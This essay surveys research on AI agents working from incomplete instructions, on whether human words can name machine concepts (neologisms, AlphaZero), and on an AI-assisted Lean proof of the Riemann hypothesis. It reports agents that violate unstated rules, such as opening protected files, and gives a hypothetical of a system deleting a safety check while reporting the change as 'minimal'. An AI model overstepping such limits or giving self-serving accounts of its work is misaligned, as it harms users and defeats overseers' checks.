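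Other studies have compared performance on the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let the agents ask a simulated person for that information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, the background or the rules of 48 tasks either ambiguous or missing, and ran 20,160 trials.

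Liu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what is missing. In their main example, payments on a website keep timing out, and the owner asks the agent to make the site retry them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. An agent could find all the missing requirements in the 64 tasks by reading the project's files or running experiments.

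| Test | Success with complete instructions | Success with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, four models | 75–89% | 4–24% |
| Liu and colleagues, eight strongest models, first attempt | 61–83% | 3–28% |
| Huang and colleagues, average of all systems | 77% | 0–34%, depending on the gap |

These results show that agents able to do the work often fail to find out what they haven't been told. They don't mean that everyday requests fail this often, because the researchers deliberately removed information that the tasks needed.

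The 0% in the last row comes from tasks where the request left out a rule about what the agent must not do, such as opening protected files. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks but kept to the unstated rules in 4.7% of runs, and never did both in the same run. This standard is harsh, since nobody had told them the rule. But employers also leave such rules unsaid, and a user may not notice the violation because the work looks finished.

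Many failures in the tests by Liu and colleagues had little to do with the wording of the instruction. In 72 of the 100 failed runs they examined, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a check whose output showed the problem but didn't fix it. Making agents write a plan first did not raise the success rate for any of the three models they tried this with.

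### How much do questions help?

Agents can do much better when they ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that programming agents with incomplete instructions did up to 74% better when they could interact with the user. Huang and colleagues did not answer their agents' questions, but estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if every question had received a complete answer. Success would have risen from 12.5% to about 37% when the instructions left out the goal, but only from 0% to 3% when they left out a rule, mainly because agents seldom asked.

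The difference makes sense because an agent without a goal has an obvious question to ask, while nothing in the request points to a rule that nobody mentioned. Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked more often when several objects could fit the description, because they could ask which one the user meant. The agents did not ask noticeably more often when the action was dangerous.

Clarification also helps less when it comes late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they supplied missing information at fixed points during a task. In one set of tasks with missing goals, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time without the information and 80% with it from the start.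 The success rate was 78% when the information came a tenth of the way through and 50% when it came at three tenths. At seven tenths, the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained useful until about halfway through.

Models do not ask for clarification at the right time on their own. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through, which is much too late to learn the goal.

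Many gaps in a request only appear during the work, so an agent can't resolve them all by asking questions at the start. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the instructions alone. An agent should probably settle the goal first, then explore, and then ask about details as they come up.

The agent also needs to ask good questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a useful question must affect the outcome and be one the user can answer. The owner of the website with failing payments could not have explained how the payment system behaves after a timeout. But if the agent had read the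 records first, it could have told the owner that some of these customers had already paid and asked whether to check before charging them again, which anyone could answer.

The ability to ask good questions seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

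### Chat, screens or both?

Neither chat nor graphical interfaces consistently do better in studies that compare them. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a small exploratory study, people used both a chatbot and a dashboard. Eight felt more confident with the chatbot, eight felt more confident with the dashboard, and four felt equally confident with both. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reviews earlier research, most of it from before today's language models, and reports that chat is easier to learn. But chat's appeal can fade for decisions people make repeatedly, as they get used to a graphical interface.

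Language models can now also build a screen for the task at hand. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people consistently preferred such interfaces to chat, with an improvement of 72% in the most favourable comparison. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers worked through 100 tasks, with three using text and three using a generated interface on each. Tasks took an average of 3.4 exchanges with text and 1.2 with the generated interface.

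That comparison favours the generated interface. One form can contain five questions, so one exchange may take as much effort as several messages. The researchers also chose only tasks for which the generated interface had worked in every trial session. Models don't always design good interfaces. *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (Sawicki, Leś and colleagues, 2026) found that models from January 2025 could only partly adapt a design to different kinds of user.

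Some people in the technology industry think language will be enough for almost everything. Baldry attributes the phrase "Language is the universal interface" to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Language lets people ask about any subject without waiting for someone to design a screen for it. Baldry objects that an empty text box doesn't show people what they can ask for. He once built an app that drew shapes on request, and found it frustrating because users could not tell which shapes it could draw, a problem a menu would have solved.

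Another view, closer to Dijkstra's, is that people can start with ordinary language but need exact notation for serious work. An engineer could turn "never charge an order twice" into an automatic test and run it on every new version of the payment software. The test would catch violations that someone reading the code might miss. But most people can't read code, so they would have to rely on an expert or check examples, such as what happens to one order after a timeout.

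The evidence best supports an interface that mixes words, pictures and controls. Baldry could describe the trip in a sentence or two, compare flights in a table, adjust the price limit with a slider and press a button to pay. Language could still be the main interface, because people would use it for the parts of a request that no designer had anticipated.

### Does a more capable system make this easier?

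A more capable system should be better at guessing what people leave out, but current results suggest that this skill is partly separate from following complete instructions. Of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, the two from OpenAI did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth when the instructions had gaps. The newest models may do better, since most of these tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier.

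A system that is much better at guessing what people want could still leave them with more to correct, because it would do more on each instruction. If a system makes *n* choices that its user cares about and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong, the user has *ne* mistakes to find, on average. A job with 20 choices and a 5% error rate produces one mistake, while a job with 2,000 choices produces ten even if the error rate drops to 0.5%. More capability reduces the number of mistakes per instruction only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of choices rises.

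Some mistakes also matter more than others. A badly chosen font is easy to change, while a misunderstanding about the goal can spoil all the work that follows. A system could limit the damage by showing drafts early and keeping its work reversible, so the user could correct a wrong guess before much depended on it. This would also help people who don't know what they want until they see it.

The obvious safeguard for irreversible steps is for the agent to ask permission first. Ji and colleagues report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic was concerned enough about "approval fatigue" to offer a mode with fewer interruptions. People would be more likely to read the requests if agents asked only before actions such as deleting a database or paying for a flight.

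## Do human words cover what a superhuman system knows?

Human words can probably describe most of what an AI system knows, but some descriptions may be too long to use often, and new words could shorten them. The evidence comes from small language models, chess and one simple game, so it is only a rough guide to superhuman AI. It also shows that a model may respond to a familiar word in a way that no person would expect.

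### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines share some concepts but each have others of their own, and that they need new words to discuss these. The paper uses "concept" broadly, to include categories, evaluations and skills.

A possible example of a concept that only a machine has comes from the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game, which it won. It may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had never noticed, but nobody has yet identified one.

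Concepts that people and a model seem to share may also differ. OpenAI found a single activation in a network that roughly tracked whether a piece of writing was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a separate label, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that the activation may not match what people mean by sentiment.

A good new word is neither too narrow nor too broad. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a listener learns almost nothing from a word as broad as "thing". "Doomscroll" caught on because it names something specific that comes up often.

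One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe any new concept with a longer combination of old ones. Tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary text depend on something like this. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that a description may always be possible, but say it could be as awkward as explaining what a house is every time one comes up. Short words also combine easily, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

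The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much time new words save. If a concept takes *d* words to describe and comes up *n* times, describing it every time takes *nd* words, while describing it once and then using a name takes about *d* + *n*. For a 200-word description that comes up 50 times, this is 10,000 words against 250, or about an hour of speech against a minute and a half. A name for something that comes up only once saves nothing, and people have to learn it first. These savings are a good reason to coin some words, but they do not show that people can't understand AI without new words, which is what the paper's title claims.

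The other objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. A few years ago models could barely write a paragraph, and now they write good poetry and code, so they seem to share more of our concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as machines overtake them.

### Do models converge on human concepts?

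The best-known argument that the gap will close starts from a claim about models alone. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that large neural networks are converging on one shared model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gave three reasons: few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

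A network gives similar lists of numbers to inputs it treats as similar. Researchers can therefore compare two networks by checking whether they place the same things close together, even if the numbers are completely different. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures.

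Although the language models had learned only from text, the better ones matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

Later tests have mostly weakened the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct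 for this, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer went with their pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the convergence in overall layout largely disappeared, but the networks still partly matched in which items they placed close together.

Even that agreement may depend on using a small collection of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model might choose a car in the same pose, and a language model a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between vision and language models' closest matches fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So vision and language models agree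 on broad categories, but not on which members of a category are most alike.

Koepke and colleagues also ranked language models by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that agreement with vision models levels off among recent language models. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. This is slight evidence against the idea that a long enough description can replace any concept, though a caption could contain all the necessary information and a language model might still organise it differently from a vision model.

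Language models do not always agree closely with each other either. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 of them arranged the same sentences. The models scored about 0.53 for the overall arrangement and 0.10 for each sentence's closest neighbours, where 1 is perfect agreement. Koepke and colleagues found much closer agreement on fine detail among six language models, perhaps partly because Wu and Khosla included older designs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging to. Low agreement on detail and strong evidence for convergence could both be right if models converge mostly on broad categories.

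Even if models are converging with each other, they may not be converging on human concepts. If better models all approach the same accurate picture of the world, and the human picture is less accurate, they could become more alike as they move away from human concepts.

Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used the answers to map how similar the objects were according to each model, then compared the maps with one based on the judgements of more than 12,000 people. Training a model to follow instructions made its map more human-like, but the model's size made little difference. The largest model had 42 billion parameters,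 so the result may not hold for larger ones.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models were closer to people on meanings related to time and perception, but that size helped less with emotion, social situations, and cause and effect. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated 240 sentences much as people did, but that the patterns behind the ratings differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Size had little effect among the three Gemma models it compared.

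Growth alone therefore does not seem to close the gap. But these tests all use things that people already have words for, such as lions and slang, so they cannot detect concepts that only machines have. Superhuman performance does not prove that such concepts exist either. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but it uses a familiar idea of multiplication, and a chess program can win by searching more moves ahead than its opponent.

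### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to give a model a new word without changing anything else about it. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and worked in six steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing settings can change.
2. Add one new word to its vocabulary. The new word's list of numbers, called its embedding, starts as a copy of the list for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
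3. Collect examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. Each consists of a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, an answer that shows the behaviour and an ordinary answer that does not.
4. Adjust only the new embedding until the model tends to give the first kind of answer.
5. Ask the model what the word means.
6. Put the model's explanation in place of the word and check whether it has the same effect.

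The fourth step is to choose the embedding *e* that minimises the average of a loss *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) over 2,100 examples, where *x* is the question with the new word, *y*⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and *y*⁻ is the ordinary answer. The loss is low when the model gives *y*⁺ a high probability, especially compared with *y*⁻.

The sixth step is necessary because the model might simply invent a meaning. To score each word or explanation, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between ordinary and target behaviour it closed:

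(score with the word − ordinary score) / (target score − ordinary score).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of that gap. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the examples did.

| Target behaviour | New word | English description | First one-word synonym |
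|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap, the descriptions 83%, and the first synonym the model offered 25%. The low figure for synonyms suggests that one existing word is often a poor substitute for a new one. But the descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, and the whole difference comes from one behaviour, frequent use of "like". Excluding that behaviour, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. These results fit the view that existing words are enough if the speaker can use plenty of them.

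However, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write those descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini may also have picked up clues from the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content.

A high score also does not prove that a description is accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers called for random words or strings of characters, or a refusal to engage. It scored 127%, probably because gibberish is even less correct than an ordinary wrong answer. A reader would have learned from it that the word made answers bad, but would have been wrong about how.

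All seven behaviours already have English names, so the experiment does not show that a new word can capture an idea people lack. Hewitt and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they trained one word to mean "an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability". People cannot easily judge this property by reading, but they could use the new word to request it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the word, but only 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

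In these experiments Gemma could read the new words but not write them, so it could not use them to tell people anything. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that would let a model write its new word, but for a different purpose. The word stands for an unwanted trait, and developers use it in the prompt during further training and remove it before releasing the model.

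### When a machine understands a word differently

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. In an informal trial, they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word, and one of them was "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma ended a tiramisu recipe with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

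The same phrase also cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because both models treat it as a request to be brief, while English speakers would not use it that way.

"Lack" is not completely arbitrary, since a person might guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out. Google made both models, so they may have learned from similar text, and the result may not extend to other companies' models. It is still good evidence that a word's effect on a machine can differ from its meaning to people. Some of the other synonyms were just as odd. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer, for example, made Gemma's replies more flattering.

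Differences like this could cause more trouble than a missing word, because both sides may carry on without noticing that they mean different things by the same word. When a concept has no name, people at least know that they need an explanation. Suppose an engineer asks for a "minimal" change to a program, meaning one that affects as few features as possible, and the system takes "minimal" to mean the fewest lines of code. The system could delete a safety check with a one-line change and report, truthfully by its own definition, that the change was minimal. The engineer would find the mistake only by looking at what the system did.

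Models have trouble with people's new words too. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation on average. Developers would therefore have to keep both people and models up to date on a shared vocabulary.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

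Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn from a machine something no person knows. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025).

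The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned only recently. AlphaZero explores many continuations before choosing a move. They compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a pattern in its activations that was stronger in the preferred continuation.

In symbols, let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ those after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* such that

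*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*,

where the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Many lists of weights could satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, Σ|*v*ᵢ|, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Each resulting list is a candidate concept.

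Most candidates were useless, because they were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
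- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in games between strong human players. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters (0.024 × 0.729 = 0.0175). The researchers then turned the survivors into chess puzzles.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each test had 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, which gives the numbers in the last column. The study does not match names to scores.

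| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But one of them improved by only one puzzle, and four players are too few to generalize even to other grandmasters. The study also had no control group, so it can't rule out that the second set of puzzles was easier or that the players had warmed up. They may also have learned only that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, not any particular concept.

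A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule out these explanations. Schut and colleagues ran that comparison only with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random ones.

The players' comments suggest that some of them learned something specific. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which tempted the opponent to push a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seemed to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

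Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through example puzzles because they thought people and machines might need a new language to discuss such ideas. The study gives some evidence that people can learn what a machine knows, but it does not test whether they could have learned it from words.

After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms that it provoked the pawn move. The idea seems to have been harder to find than to describe. Other ideas may be harder to describe, and the filter for teachability would probably have removed many of them.

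### An experiment with a control group

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with an easier task. The researchers paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of links. People usually avoid links that lose them points, but the best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each.

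The participants belonged to 30 groups, each with five "generations" of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three of the first eight players were computer programs trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations could choose a player from the previous generation to watch and copy. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy. In the 15 groups that began with machines, people learned it from the machines, and in nine of those groups it lasted until the final generation, long after the machines had gone. Because Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, this is much better evidence that people learned from a machine than the chess study is.

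In each generation of the groups that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people could also describe the strategy in words. Nobody passed those descriptions on, so the strategy spread by example, as in the chess study. But it would have been easy to explain in plain English as "take the losses early", so an idea can be very hard to find and still need no new words.

People learn more easily from some machine discoveries than from others. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, which helped people play Go better, with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions about proteins from it.

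### Could some ideas be closed to people?

Philosophical views differ on whether people will be able to understand what machines discover. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans may never be able to understand some truths.

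Deutsch argues from the theory of computation. A computer that can carry out a small set of basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. People can carry out those operations too, with pencil and paper if necessary. So a machine might think faster or remember more than people, but it could not do any kind of thinking that people can't. People can also use computers to make up for their lack of speed and memory, and can invent new concepts and words whenever they need them to explain something.

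Carrying out a program is not the same as understanding it, however. With enough time, someone could do by hand all the arithmetic behind one of AlphaZero's moves and still have no idea why the move was good. Deutsch could reply that a better explanation of the move exists and that people can find it. But this assumes that there is always an explanation short enough for people to use. At an ordinary reading speed of 230 words a minute, an explanation of a trillion words would take over 8,000 years to read, even without breaks. Deutsch could be right about what people can understand in principle while much of it remains out of reach in practice. (AI-written proofs raise a similar problem even when every term in them is familiar.)

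McGinn argues that evolution probably left human minds with limits, as it did the minds of other animals. A monkey can understand things that a rat cannot, but no monkey will ever understand what an electron is. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People observe their own consciousness by introspection and observe brains with their senses, but he argues that neither method can reveal what connects them. If he is right, a name for the connection would not help, because nobody could learn what it meant.

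Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. He thinks people crossed a threshold when they became able to create explanations of any kind, much as a simple computer becomes universal once it has the right few operations. That is possible, but it is hard for us to know whether we have crossed such a threshold. McGinn's argument has a similar weakness, since the limits of monkeys show that some minds cannot grasp some truths, but not that any particular truth is beyond human minds.

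Experiments can settle only part of this dispute. If people learn a machine's concept, that concept is not closed to them, and the results from chess and the points game suggest that people can learn many ideas nobody has thought of. But no number of successes could prove that people can learn everything. Nor would a failure prove that a concept is closed to them, because a better teacher or more time might have helped.

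Experiments can settle the more practical question of whether words are enough to teach a particular concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach people one of its concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. Researchers would then test whether those people can predict how the concept applies to new cases. If it were a chess concept, the people would have to say how strongly it was present in a position they had never seen.

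Researchers could randomly assign players to receive a written description of a concept, examples of it, both, or random positions. If players given only the description did as well as those given both, existing words would be enough for that concept. If examples helped but descriptions did not, people could learn the concept but would have trouble discussing it, and a new word might be worth coining.

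Even if people can't grasp some concepts, words for them could still be useful. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they can order an elm from a nursery because somebody there knows the difference. In the same way, a person could use a word to ask a system for more solutions of a kind only the system can recognise. The person would depend on the system to apply the word correctly, and could judge its use of the word only by whether the solutions worked.

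## Can people understand results they could not have reached?

Mathematics in 2026 is the best test of this question, because AI systems have now proved theorems that people had tried to prove for generations. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. Computers certified the proof within a day, but a mathematician might need years to read it, so people could be sure of the result long before they understood it.

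### A proof that came as code

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* above 1, it is the endless sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so mark points on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) cites an online database of more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line. But there are infinitely many, so no finite list can prove the hypothesis.

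The zeros matter because they control how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November by guiding an internal version of Claude in conversation. He started with a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem in a different number system. The method limits how many points there can be. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeated zeros separately. If someone can build a polynomial that has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *Nm* ≤ *d*, so there are at most *d*/*m* points. If the degree is 1,000 and each zero is repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 points. But whole numbers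 have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, and Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating a whole number.

Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge says Claude had tens of ideas as surprising as this one. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

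The overall plan is easier to follow than the details. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts put a ceiling on a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*. Over certain long stretches, the sum never rises much above √*x*.
2. A zero to the right of the line would break that ceiling. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the sum, and the wave's height grows like *x*^β. If β were 0.6, then at *x* = 10²⁰ this would be 10¹², a hundred times √*x*. So there are no zeros to the right.
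3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step.

On 20 November Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. According to the note, a version in ordinary language came to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he called this a joke, but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still reported the figure as fact in December.

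### Why people can trust a proof nobody has read

A person reading one line a second would need about 4,700 hours, or 590 eight-hour days, to read 17 million lines. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, can check them instead. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Versions in C#, Rust and Java all accepted the whole proof, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

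On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*).

The kernel confirms that the code proves the theorem it states, but a person still has to read that statement and confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. In this case that was quick. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. The statement is also older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how it was added to Lean's library. Because the definition is there, the American Institute of Mathematics can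 state the hypothesis in a single line of Lean.

A careful reader also looks for hidden assumptions. A programmer can add axioms, or claims accepted without proof, to a Lean file, and can skip a proof by writing "sorry" in its place. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains how to detect both. Lean's library depends on three standard axioms, and the checkers confirmed that Alpöge's proof uses no other assumptions.

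These precautions are necessary. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs recently turned out to have a flawed statement or a non-standard assumption. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. Its code passes the kernel but assumes three results from elsewhere. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that someone still has to check that these results match the published theorems.

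Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through it. People can read a proof of that length, but it takes months and they can miss errors. They could therefore rely on the proof Alpöge announced sooner, even though nobody could read it.

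In his project, Alpöge guided Claude in ordinary language, which let him suggest a loose analogy before anyone knew how to make it exact. Claude then wrote the exact version in Lean. This partly supports Dijkstra's case for formal notation, but people only had to read a tiny part of the code.

### Where no exact statement exists

Most questions outside mathematics can't be stated precisely enough for a proof checker to verify an answer. A formal version of "This drug is safe for older patients" would have to include an exact definition of "safe" and, much harder, an exact description of the patients' bodies. An engineer can use Lean to prove that a bridge in a mathematical model will carry a certain load, but not that the real steel matches the model. In policy, people disagree about what counts as success. If a system proved that some tax would maximise total income, critics could reply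 that income was the wrong thing to maximise.

Software is a partial exception. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. An engineer can state a rule such as "never charge an order twice" exactly, but a proof covers only the rules that someone has stated.

Testing also lets people trust something they don't understand. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. A treatment designed by a superhuman system could go through the same trials. But trials take years and can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no such case (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰).

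Trials also need many similar cases. A government that follows an AI system's plan for a banking crisis gets one attempt, so it can judge the plan beforehand only by the reasons the system gives. People would therefore depend most on explanations where they had the fewest other ways to check the answer.

### How far the explaining has come

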